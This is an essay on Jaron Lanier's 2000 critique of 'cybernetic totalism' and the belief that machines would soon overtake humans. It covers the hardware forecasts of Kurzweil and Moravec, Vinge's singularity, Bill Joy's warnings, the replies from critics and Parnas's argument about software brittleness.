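# Jaron Lanier's "Cybernetic Totalism" Critique of the Inevitable Singularity

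## Why many technologists around 2000 expected machines to succeed humans

In September 2000, the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier used the term "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto* for six linked beliefs that treat information processing as a complete account of reality, people and history. The sixth was that computers were improving so quickly that they would overtake human beings and transform life on Earth within a few decades. Lanier thought software was too poor for this to happen that soon, and that people who called it inevitable were excusing themselves from responsibility for what they built. Technologists and philosophers have argued over both points since.

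Lanier was an insider. He entered college at 15 and coined the term "virtual reality" before he turned 25, according to Cave's profile *Artificial Stupidity*, first published in Salon. Virtual reality means computer-generated surroundings that a user in goggles and gloves can look around and handle. Lanier founded VPL, the first company to try to build it, and by 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative. Harvey Blume wrote in The American Prospect that the initiative aimed to build virtual reality into the internet, so that people in different places would feel they were in the same room.

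The essay appeared on Edge, a website that began in 1996 as the online version of the Reality Club. Since 1981, this informal group of intellectuals had met in restaurants, lofts and museums to present their work and have the others challenge it. Edge continued this practice by publishing invited replies alongside its essays.

Lanier attributed the forecast to Ray Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; and Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom. Kurzweil and Moravec did most of the calculations behind it. The word "singularity" entered the discussion mainly through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University.

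### The arithmetic of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation, made in 1965 by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. According to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Moore first put the interval at twelve months and lengthened it in 1975, to eighteen months according to most reports and to twenty-four according to Moore. Around 2000, people commonly took the law to mean that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every eighteen months.

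A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. With a doubling time of eighteen months, ten years hold 6.67 doublings, and 2^6.67 is about 100. Thirty years hold 20 doublings, and 2^20 is 1,048,576. This is the source of the "million times faster" that recurs throughout the literature of the period. The result depends heavily on the interval:

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 30 years |
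|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1,000 times | about 1 billion times |
| 18 months | about 100 times | about 1 million times |
| 24 months | 32 times | about 33,000 times |

By the late 1990s the leading forecasters thought computing power was doubling about every year. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. He found that the doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve months by 1997. Kurzweil's explanation was that chip makers were doubling the number of transistors every two years, while each transistor was also becoming twice as fast. A machine that used both gains would become four times as powerful in two years, which is the same as doubling every year.

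### From chips to brains

To get a date from a growth curve, each forecaster needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because physiologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. The human retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina's million detections per image at ten images a second would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS.

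Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, provided a rough check on the estimate of the brain's computing power. It ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to something as unnatural as chess. This is a weak test, since almost any fraction would have seemed plausible.

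The fastest supercomputers of 1998 already managed a few million MIPS. Moravec did not expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on when the hardware would cost about $1,000. He expected this in the 2020s. His earlier book *Mind Children* (1988) had similarly predicted human-equivalent power in a personal computer in about forty years. Going from the 500 MIPS available to an individual AI program in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would reach that level around 2016 if each doubling took twelve months, 2024 if it took eighteen, and 2033 if it took twenty-four.

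None of this yields a mind unless somebody also writes the programs. Moravec argued that programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better machines. A computer could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built rules at 10 MIPS, and began to learn unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS. He attributed the long disappointment of artificial intelligence to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990 budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, so a typical project still had only about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. Since 1990 the figure had doubled yearly, and machines had started to recognise speech and drive across country. The pattern was real enough, but the evidence came mostly from perception and games, and Moravec acknowledged that the vision data ended at around 10,000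 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of the power at which he expected a machine to think like a person.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed in a different way, by counting its connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 20 million billion calculations a second. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised chips could perform about 2 billion such calculations a second. If that speed doubled every year, it would roughly match the brain's by 2020, after 23 doublings. He expected an ordinary $1,000 personal computer, which was less suited to the task, to match the brain by 2025, and supercomputers to do so around 2010.

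Kurzweil's total is 200 times Moravec's, though the two men were not counting quite the same operations. The difference hardly affected either forecast, because if computing power doubles every year, an error of 200 times in the target moves the date by less than eight years. This explains much of the confidence of the period, since a forecaster could badly misjudge the brain's computing power and still predict the right century. A much larger error could delay the date by decades. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reported on a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines had held the year before. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines of 1992 short by a factor of ten billion.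 Even that gap would take only about fifty years to close at eighteen months a doubling, provided the doubling continued.

Kurzweil addressed software more explicitly than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He wrote that a machine with the brain's capacity would not automatically have its flexibility, and that the organisation and content of that capacity mattered just as much. He proposed two ways of getting them. Engineers could scan a brain and copy its circuitry, or they could train large neural networks, webs of simple simulated neurons that learn from examples, until the machines could read, and then have them read the world's literature. In his scenario for 2029, a $1,000 computer would have the capacity of a thousand brains, and most people would accept machines' claims to be conscious. By 2099, humans and computers would no longer be clearly distinct.

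### The singularity and the law of accelerating returns

Many technologists expected machines to surpass the human brain after matching it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge called it the singularity, and defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The idea is that people can't foresee what minds far beyond their own will do, just as animals can't foresee human affairs. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

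Writers used the word "singularity" differently. In the 1950s John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress going ever faster. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, whether it arose in a computer, in a network, in people closely linked to computers or in biologically improved humans. In its broadest sense, the word means a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and events become unpredictable. A singularitarian is someone who expects that moment and, in the narrower sense used in 2000, someone who works to bring it about safely.

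Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to arrive. If the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than Moravec supposed, hardware progress might level off early in the new century because engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design. The world would then have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so thinking machines would probably arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

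Kurzweil explained the exponential growth of computing with a general theory. His law of accelerating returns holds that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. DNA, for example, gave living things a way to record successful designs and build on them. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, and by the 1990s they were using existing computers to design new ones. To show that the trend was older than the chip, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from 1900 to 1998. The computing power that $1,000 could buy had grown exponentially through five successive technologies: mechanical, electromechanical, vacuum tube, single transistor and integrated circuit. He expected Moore's law to end by about 2020, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms thick, and a sixth technology to continue the exponential growth.

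Edward Rothstein, speaking in an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this the most startling part of the book. If Kurzweil was right, the speed of change did not depend on any particular invention or material. The claim comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people choose. Vinge reached a similar conclusion, arguing that economic and military competition would drive somebody to build such machines even if every government feared them.

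Some academics held these minority opinions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used the same kinds of estimates of the brain's computing power and trends in hardware to argue the case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the new century.

### Bill Joy's alarm

The forecast reached a much wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) dated his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, in which Joy found a passage about people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Society gradually becomes so complicated and so dependent on the machines, without anyone seizing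 power, that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but admitted, with difficulty, that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Joy found a calmer account of machine succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the dominant intelligence on Earth, in Moravec's book *Robot* (1999). Moravec compared humanity to the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes on the robots' output might support humans in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Kurzweil expected people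 to merge with their machines instead of losing to them, but Joy doubted that the result would still be human.

Joy, who designed microprocessors, had expected until 1999 that Moore's law would run into physical limits around 2010. News of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, changed his mind. He now expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000, about the increase that doubling every eighteen months would produce. An intelligent robot seemed possible by the same date, and he thought it was a small step from there to robots that copied themselves.

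Joy most feared technologies that could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism, robot or microscopic machine that can reproduce may spread beyond anyone's control. Drexler had already described artificial "bacteria" that could reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario specialists call "gray goo". Joy argued that the new technologies would require mainly knowledge, rather than the rare materials and large, protected programmes needed for nuclear weapons, so small groups and even individuals could use them. Companies were developing these technologies for profit with little public discussion.

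Joy rejected two escapes. Colonising space would abandon most people, and a defensive shield would be about as dangerous as the technology it defended against. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant halting development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on. Enforcement would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, in commercial as well as military laboratories, and an ethical code for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath. He admitted that industry would resist the loss of secrecy. Unlike Vinge, he thought there was still time to change course.

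Joy's doubts about software and engineers fit poorly with the rest of his article. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, but wrote that it remained fragile, that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and that engineers tend to overestimate their abilities. He took this as a reason to fear accidents but did not change the timetable. Cave thought the same fragility marked the difference between Joy, who condemned science for what it could do, and Lanier, who condemned it for failing to recognise its limits.

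## The September 2000 essay and its charge that this expectation was an ideology

*One Half a Manifesto* came out in late September 2000, about five months after Joy's article. On 26 September, J. R. Molloy (2000) called it a "whining diatribe" in *Jaron Lanier in Edge.org on "Cybernetic Totalists"*, a message to the mailing list of the extropians, who hoped technology would free people from their biological limits. Three days later Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, pasted the text into a message to the same list because Edge had spread it over fourteen web pages. Edge now dates the essay 10 November on the essay's own page and 11 November in its archive for 2000. These later dates may reflect when Edge added Lanier's answer to his critics, which readers were quoting by 16 November. *Wired* printed a version in its December issue.

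Lanier called the essay half a manifesto because he had left out what he was in favour of. He wrote that he had never enjoyed computer science more, and that a full manifesto would have described the computer culture he admired. In conversation with Cave, he gave Napster's file-sharing community and the open-source software movement as examples.

### Six linked beliefs

Lanier offered what he called a partial list of the beliefs that make up cybernetic totalism. In plain words, they are:

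1. Patterns of information, of the kind computers process, are the best and final way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience, meaning what it feels like to see a colour or be afraid, either does not exist or is a side effect of no importance.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best explanation of all creativity and culture as well as of living things.
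5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that life and matter become as easy to change as software supposedly is. Computers will then overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier thought a person had to accept the first five beliefs before accepting the last. Roughly, the reasoning is that if information is the whole truth about reality, then people are information too, and a computer could in principle run the same patterns. This description obviously leaves out experience, so the believer has to deny experience or treat it as unimportant. A humanlike machine now looks possible, but somebody still has to write its software, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. The believer therefore appeals to Darwin, since programs might evolve as animals did, without anyone having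 to understand them. If faster chips also produce better programs, machines will soon design their own successors and take over. Lanier explained how Darwin and self-designing machines fit into this reasoning, but left the earlier steps largely implicit in the order of his list.

Lanier believed that the forecasts of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler followed almost inevitably from a worldview that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had expressed most sharply. He wondered in print whether they accepted these forecasts. Dennett thought people were machines, but his reply suggests that he did not accept all of them. According to Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), in *Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, Dennett called it a foolish technocratic fantasy to expect that cell repair would soon make people physically immortal, because the idea badly underestimated the complexity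 of life.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, rejected a different item on the list. He agreed with Lanier that experience is real and important, but this did not change his timetable. Another extropian, Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, agreed with most of the list but changed the order of events. He expected faster hardware to bring better software only after somebody had built or copied a human-level mind, since more computing power would then mean more and faster minds working on the problem.

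These disagreements show that accepting one of the six beliefs does not always commit a person to the next. The beliefs might still describe a movement, because people can share a set of ideas out of habit, loyalty or taste. Lanier acknowledged that his opponents did not all think alike.

Lanier chose the word "cybernetic" somewhat reluctantly. Cybernetics, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener conceived it in the 1940s, is the study of how systems steer themselves by feedback. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm, much as a helmsman keeps correcting a ship's course. Lanier admired this comparison and thought Wiener had explored it humanely. But he objected to treating it as the only comparison worth making, and he likened the difference to the one between humble science and dogmatic religion.

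He also asked readers to judge one of his points separately from the rest. He wrote that the forecasters had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which break, and that readers could accept or reject this whatever they thought of his "admittedly provocative" views on the five earlier beliefs. This is reasonable, because someone can be sure that the brain is a machine and still doubt, given how brittle software is, that engineers will match it by 2020. But Lanier did not keep the points separate himself. He used the faults of real computers against the belief that information is the best way to understand reality. He argued that nobody can build a computer that behaves as the theory describes, so people fool themselves when they think they understand something merely because they can model it. He added that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater,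 since a computer's function depends on the culture of the people who use it.

Fabulich defended the informational view of reality by arguing that a computer, perhaps with a source of random numbers, can simulate the known laws of physics. Scientists expect any new theory to make precise numerical predictions, and he thought a computer could reproduce those too. He concluded that nobody could describe physics that no computer could simulate, and he could not see why a self-declared pragmatist like Lanier would care about it. This goes too far, because mathematicians can exactly define functions that no computer can calculate. It also misses Lanier's objection, which was that a computer model could never be the only favoured way of understanding something. That could be true even if a computer could simulate everything. Fabulich came close to conceding the point when he admitted that he could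 defend his preference for numerical theories only by appealing to the values of his own culture.

### A creed built into products

Lanier accused the forecasters of holding an ideology, not just of getting a date wrong. He objected to Marxism partly because many of its claims were false, but mainly because it claimed to be the one complete path to understanding life, and he saw the same ambition in cybernetic totalism. Some of its adherents described culture as a collection of "memes", ideas that compete for space in people's heads rather like viruses. People who think this way have little need to pay attention to a particular time and place, because they see it as only another arrangement of the same bits. Lanier called this "campus imperialism", the habit of claiming that one's own discipline contains all the others. Physicists had enjoyed that position for much of the twentieth century.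 Technologists had a stronger claim to it because they were changing how everyone lived, and he thought this tempted them to believe that they also understood reality.

Lanier called the creed's sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of history, and saw in it the same sense of destiny as in some of the worst ideologies. He accused believers of putting up with obvious faults in present software for the sake of a future that might never arrive. As Harvey Blume described this attitude in The American Prospect, programmers have little reason to write good programs now if computers will soon write and repair their own.

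Lanier thought cybernetic totalism could become bigger than the ideas of Freud or Marx, because its believers built the technology that everyone else used. Freud and Marx had to persuade people, whereas a programmer can put an assumption into a product and millions of users then have to work around it, even if they have never heard of the theory. Lanier told Cave that he had found his friends' beliefs harmless while only an obscure group held them. Then the internet boom made his friends famous and attracted investors to their ideas.

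Lanier took modest examples from everyday software. Microsoft Word kept capitalising the "i" when he tried to shorten "tele-immersion" to "tele-i". PowerPoint shrank the type when he added too many words to a slide. Web browsers filled in an address after he had typed three letters. He believed that programmers added these features because they wanted to see computers as creatures, and that users suffered as a result. As a remedy he proposed a Hippocratic oath for computer scientists, with a more ordinary purpose than Joy's. He thought programmers should not sacrifice a user to the future of thinking machines, just as doctors may not sacrifice a patient to the future of medicine.

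This evidence is thin. Lanier reported that almost everyone he asked hated the features in Word and PowerPoint, but he cited no designer who had added them because of a belief in artificial intelligence. A company might add them because it expects them to sell. Fabulich's reply was sarcastic but gave a good counterexample, which was that Google also guesses what people want, and they like it. The two cases differ somewhat, since a search engine lets the user choose among the results, while Word changed what Lanier had written. But that difference is about who makes the final decision, and a designer can get that right or wrong with any view about machine minds. Lanier's more general point, that designers' assumptions affect people who never chose them, still stands even if he was wrong about Word.

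Some of the people Lanier described took offence. An editor at the Foresight Institute, introducing *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"* on the nanotechnology group's news site, summed up the argument as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded". The editor recalled Lanier once telling him that his extropianism was "contaminated by compassion and humility", and thought Lanier still assumed that anyone who looked forward to a posthuman future must hate humanity. This is a complaint about Lanier's manners and does not address whether the forecasters held their beliefs dogmatically.

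Anders Sandberg's *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"* (2000) took up that question. Sandberg was a Swedish transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to improve on human nature, and so the kind of reader Lanier had in mind. He thought the attack often missed its target, but agreed to some extent that the movement had produced a great deal of badly thought-out writing, some of it his own. He argued that transhumanists would have to think more carefully if they wanted real influence, because loose ideas about a technological destiny could do harm when combined with powerful technology. He suggested that they either write a good rebuttal or, better, supply the missing half of Lanier's manifesto.

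### The Turing test in reverse

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either. If the judge cannot reliably tell which is which, Turing suggested, we may as well accept that the machine thinks. Lanier described a machine that passes as gaining the moral and intellectual status of a person, but Turing's paper was about thinking and made no claim about moral status.

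Lanier objected that a machine could pass the Turing test either because it had become more like a person or because the person had become less intelligent and more like a machine. He thought the second was happening every day, whenever people put up with stupid software. His main example was the American credit rating, for which lenders relied on what he considered pathetically simple programs. People who knew this would borrow money they did not need, to build the kind of record that scored well, and their foolish behavior made the software look clever. He added that lenders kept trusting the scores even during a wave of personal bankruptcies at a time of low unemployment and great prosperity.

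Fabulich wrote that he had no idea what Lanier was talking about. He saw the Turing test as an initiation that a machine had to go through before people accepted it as a fellow thinker, which he considered entirely different from putting up with a technology. He was right about the credit example, since Turing's judge would have to mistake the machine for a person, and a borrower who games a scoring program does not.

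Lanier also overstated his conclusion. He wrote that there was no "epistemological difference" between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of badly designed software, meaning that an observer could not tell them apart. An observer often can, by choosing a task in which nobody makes allowances for the machine. Nobody simplified chess so that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov. But in conversation, or in an office where the staff have learned which entries a program accepts, people do make allowances, often without noticing. To judge the program in those settings, an observer has to find out how much its users have adapted to it. This rule about evidence is sound whether or not machines can think.

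Lanier then called artificial intelligence "better understood as a belief system instead of a technology". He wrote that researchers had sold poor software under a series of names, first "expert systems" and lately "intelligent agents". He described his argument as a case for the practical advantages of disbelief, since people who do not expect computers to become intelligent are less willing to tolerate bad programs. That may be a reason to want more sceptical engineers, but it does not show that the sceptics are right. Sandberg complained that Lanier had dismissed artificial intelligence out of hand, and this part of the essay offers little else on whether anyone could build it.

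Bryan Moss (2000), in another message headed *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, read Lanier as making a more defensible claim, that autonomy has no technological benefit because nobody can use a device that acts for itself. This fits what Lanier told Cave, that designers should stop imagining the computer as a peer with opinions and put the person in charge. On this reading, the argument is about what engineers should try to make, and it would still apply if they could make autonomous devices.

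One passage about Turing gets the dates wrong. Lanier wondered whether Turing had argued for machine sentience as a psychological escape from sexuality and death, and placed the argument in the period when Turing was undergoing hormone treatment intended to reverse his homosexuality. Turing was convicted and treated in 1952, but he had published his paper on the test in October 1950 and had argued that machines could show intelligence in a 1948 report. Even if the dates had fit, speculation about Turing's motives would not have refuted his argument.

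### Experience and the circle of empathy

Lanier had argued with Dennett in person about consciousness. As Lanier told it, Dennett held that people were specialised computers and that insisting on a deeper difference was sentimental. When Lanier asked his opponents whether they experienced their own lives, they typically answered that experience was an illusion, produced because one part of the machine has to model what the rest is doing. Lanier replied that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience is the one thing that cannot be explained away as an illusion. He had once joked that certain professional philosophers were the only people who could be proved to have no inner life.

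Lanier compared attempts to prove that a computer could be conscious with the old attempts to prove the existence of God, and expected a future Kant to show that the effort was futile. Instead of trying to settle the question by argument, he asked how people should act while it stayed open. He imagined a "circle of empathy" around each person, containing the things that the person thinks deserve empathy, respect, rights and treatment as something close to an equal. Roughly speaking, liberals want to widen the circle and conservatives want to narrow it. Lanier thought that everyone has to draw it somewhere and that reason alone cannot tell them where. He left computers out of his own circle. He gave some practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but said that the choice ultimately rested on faith and had made him unpopular among his colleagues.

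Kurzweil agreed with much of this. He wrote that no instrument can detect consciousness unless its makers build philosophical assumptions into it. A scientist can therefore construct a consistent picture of the world without consciousness, which leads some people to call consciousness an illusion. Kurzweil thought this showed the limits of science. He considered consciousness the most important question about what exists, because a world that nobody experiences might as well not exist, and he left the question to philosophy and religion. He also denied in passing that he was a cybernetic totalist, a denial that was defensible at least with respect to this belief.

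Kurzweil also liked the phrase "circle of empathy", which Lanier used for the boundary around those who deserve moral consideration. Kurzweil took the circle to mark the boundary of the self, and remarked that people identify only weakly with their toes and may count loved ones as part of who they are. He could therefore praise the phrase without saying whether he would put a computer inside Lanier's circle.

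Rodney Brooks, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, was less accommodating. In the reply that Cave quoted, he urged Lanier to abandon the idea that people differ from machines "in some fundamental, ineffable way" and to accept that all matter is essentially mechanical. Lanier's argument does have a gap here, since he never explained why a brain should have experience and a computer should not, and he more or less admitted this when he appealed to faith. But his charge of ideology does not depend on that explanation. A person who agrees with Brooks about matter can still object to a theory that claims to explain everything, or to software that serves its designers' hopes at the expense of its users.

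Fabulich posed the hardest case for Lanier's circle. He asked Lanier to imagine androids that pass for human and do not know they are androids. They go to school and work, fall in love and make sacrifices for those closest to them. Lanier's future Kant then tells one of them that its tears are only programming, that it feels no terror and that its words mean nothing, and has it taken from its family. Fabulich would include such androids in his circle as a matter of his own faith, and he called excluding them bigotry.

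Fabulich accepted Lanier's rule that we decide by faith whether a machine is conscious, and showed how ugly one of the permitted decisions could be. Elsewhere in the essay, Lanier had offered a possible defence. He wrote that people are hopeless at judging minds unlike their own, and told anyone who doubted it to visit a dog show. On that view, the android's behaviour might fool us into thinking it is conscious, but we also cannot trust ourselves to rule out that a machine is conscious. Lanier's practical reasons are stronger. The computers of 2000 gave nobody any cause for sympathy, and pretending that they did harmed users. These reasons do not justify a decision about every future machine.

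### The limits of Darwinian explanation

Lanier stressed that he was not a creationist and that natural evolution was enough to produce human beings. He criticised people who hoped that software would evolve by itself, because he thought this hope excused them from trying to understand the problem. Blume, in The American Prospect, considered Darwinism the centre of the outlook because it let people translate between genes and computer code. If evolution is an algorithm, a set of simple instructions that produces complicated results, it might work on software as it did on living things.

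Lanier's main argument against this was that evolution seems brilliant at refining designs but bad at planning them. Each small change has to work well enough for the animal to survive, so a species can get stuck with a fairly good design if it would have to get worse before reaching a much better one. Evolution produced marvellous feet, claws, fins and paws but never a wheel, although a creature with wheels would do well in many places. Lanier accepted that there might be a simple explanation for why people invented the wheel and evolution did not, for example that hands can make things that DNA cannot, even if similar processes guide both. But he thought it was too early to be certain. Rational thought might have originated in evolution and still do something that nobody can yet describe and that Darwin's theory does not explain.

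He also distrusted uses of evolutionary theory outside biology. A physicist can describe every photon in the same way, but an evolutionary explanation of human behaviour is usually a story about a particular case, and a clever storyteller can make the theory support almost any position. He preferred the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that evolution tends, if anything, towards greater variety, and that humans are one unlikely product of it. He did not see evolution as progressing towards people and then towards something greater.

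Programmers had been trying to evolve software for more than ten years, and Lanier had enjoyed taking part, but their isolated successes had not made software in general any better. He wrote, "While I love Darwin, I won't count on him to write code." Fabulich agreed, but added that some other kind of program would work instead, since human creativity also obeys the laws of physics. Kurzweil did not expect human-level intelligence simply to evolve inside a computer either, and he complained that Lanier had ignored his plan to copy the brain's methods. Lanier's criticism therefore applies to those who expected intelligence to emerge by itself, but he was wrong to suppose that every forecaster relied on evolution to produce it.

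George Dyson, a historian of technology, was among those who did trust in something like evolution. In a reply that Willard McCarty (2000) forwarded to a mailing list for humanities scholars in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, Dyson praised bad code as a primordial soup. He argued that obsolete routines and crashing operating systems were bringing the digital world to life by forcing programmers towards methods that tolerate faults, as living cells do. *A truly interesting discussion at Edge.org*, a message by John Deneen (2000), includes Lanier's answer. Lanier pointed out that when an organism dies, other organisms eat it and some of its information stays in the system, whereas a crashed computer does nothing more until a person restarts it. He concluded that whatever looks biological about computers comes from the people who maintain them. This is a good reply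 to the metaphor, at least for the machines of 2000, but it leaves open whether programmers could build a system that recovers and improves without them.

### Mistaken, or likely to succeed?

In the part of his reply to the essay that McCarty quoted, Dennett asked whether the cybernetic totalists were hopelessly wrong because their dream was impossible, or whether people must not follow them because they might succeed. He had noticed the same tension in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. If the dream is impossible, it is hard to see why anyone should be alarmed by it. Dennett suggested that the best reading was that the totalists are wrong, and that if people take them seriously, they will create something evil that is different from what the totalists dream of.

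Lanier's examples fit this reading. Borrowers can distort their finances to get a better score from a program even if nobody ever builds a thinking machine. His larger fear also involved technology that only half worked, in a society that had stopped expecting better. He expected poor software to keep genetic improvement and very long life so expensive that only the richest could buy them, and he imagined the rich and everyone else becoming almost separate species.

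After improving Lanier's argument, Dennett scolded him for how he had made it. He recalled that Weizenbaum's reasoned criticisms had attracted admirers who understood almost nothing about computers and saw him only as an ally against them. Dennett expected Lanier to attract the same people and warned him that they were not his friends. He also told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism", a line that Du Pasquier quoted. The dog shows and the jokes about philosophers justified some of this scolding.

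Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, defended the way of thinking that Lanier attacked. Lanier had named him as a writer who saw reality as one big computer program running Darwin's algorithm. In the reply that Cave quoted, Kelly wrote that almost anything people examined would yield new insights if they imagined it as computer code. Lanier had already granted that such views can be useful. He wrote that it can be valid, and even beautiful, to think of a person as a gene's way of making more genes, but that it is a mistake to confuse a workable point of view with a superior one. To answer the charge, Kelly would have had to show that thinking in code gives the best understanding, or the only complete one, rather than just a useful one.

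Blume thought this was typical. In The American Prospect he complained that respondents and reviewers had picked apart Lanier's essay and haggled over practical matters, while almost nobody noticed that he objected most to totalism itself. Blume was right about Brooks and Kelly, and about most of the extropians, though Sandberg had addressed the charge and Dennett had at least asked what it meant. Blume valued the warning more than any of the predictions, because nobody can know in advance what damage a grand theory will do as it gains followers. But a warning that does not depend on any particular prediction is very hard to test, which may help explain why so few people took it up. Another reason was that Lanier had asked his readers to judge his point about real computers separately from his philosophy, and engineers could check that point against their own experience.

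## The argument that software would not keep up with hardware

Lanier's point about real computers concerned the fifth belief, that Moore's law will improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. He accepted that a machine a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, and he thought it reasonable to wonder whether such a machine could do whatever a brain does. But somebody would have to program it, and he called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that people had not become much better at writing software as computers became much faster. *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), a post on the discussion group blog Emergent Epistemology Salon, gives the subtitle of the *Wired* version as "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines".

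Lanier told Cave that he had spent much of his twenties trying to make software that did not break so easily, with the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky as his mentor, but that he "ultimately didn't pull it off". He added that all ambitious computer scientists of that age think they will succeed.

### Why software breaks instead of bending

Lanier's main complaint was that software is brittle, meaning that it tends to fail completely after a small error or change instead of getting slightly worse. One wrong character can stop a program from running at all. Lanier wrote that software "breaks before it bends". He did not explain why it should be more brittle than other things people build, though the software engineer David Parnas had done so fifteen years earlier.

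Parnas had sat on a panel advising the American government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the software. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) distinguished continuous systems from discrete ones. In a continuous system, a small change in input always produces a correspondingly small change in output. Wordyard (2007), a blog, gave the example of a radio's volume knob. Someone who knows the radio's loudness at two settings can work out its loudness anywhere between them, so an engineer can test such a system at a few points and rely on mathematics for the rest.

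A program is a discrete system: it jumps from one state to another, so a correct result in one state does not guarantee a correct result in the next. Testers cannot check every state. If a program's behaviour depends on only 100 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Checking a billion per second would take about forty trillion years. Computer chips are discrete too, but Parnas pointed out that they consist largely of many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Software has little such repetition. He called this a fundamental difference that "will not disappear with improved technology".

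Parnas's explanation helps answer an objection from the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who called the software argument flawed because it would apply to engineering in general. All engineers use imperfect tools and make mistakes, which they correct with failsafes, spare parts and quality checks. By Lanier's reasoning, Sandberg joked, every design should end up as a certified but useless pile of safety features. This is a fair reply to Lanier, who mostly listed faults, but a weaker one to Parnas. A bridge builder can allow for a good deal of error by making a beam twice as strong as necessary, but a programmer can't add a similar safety margin to a line of code.

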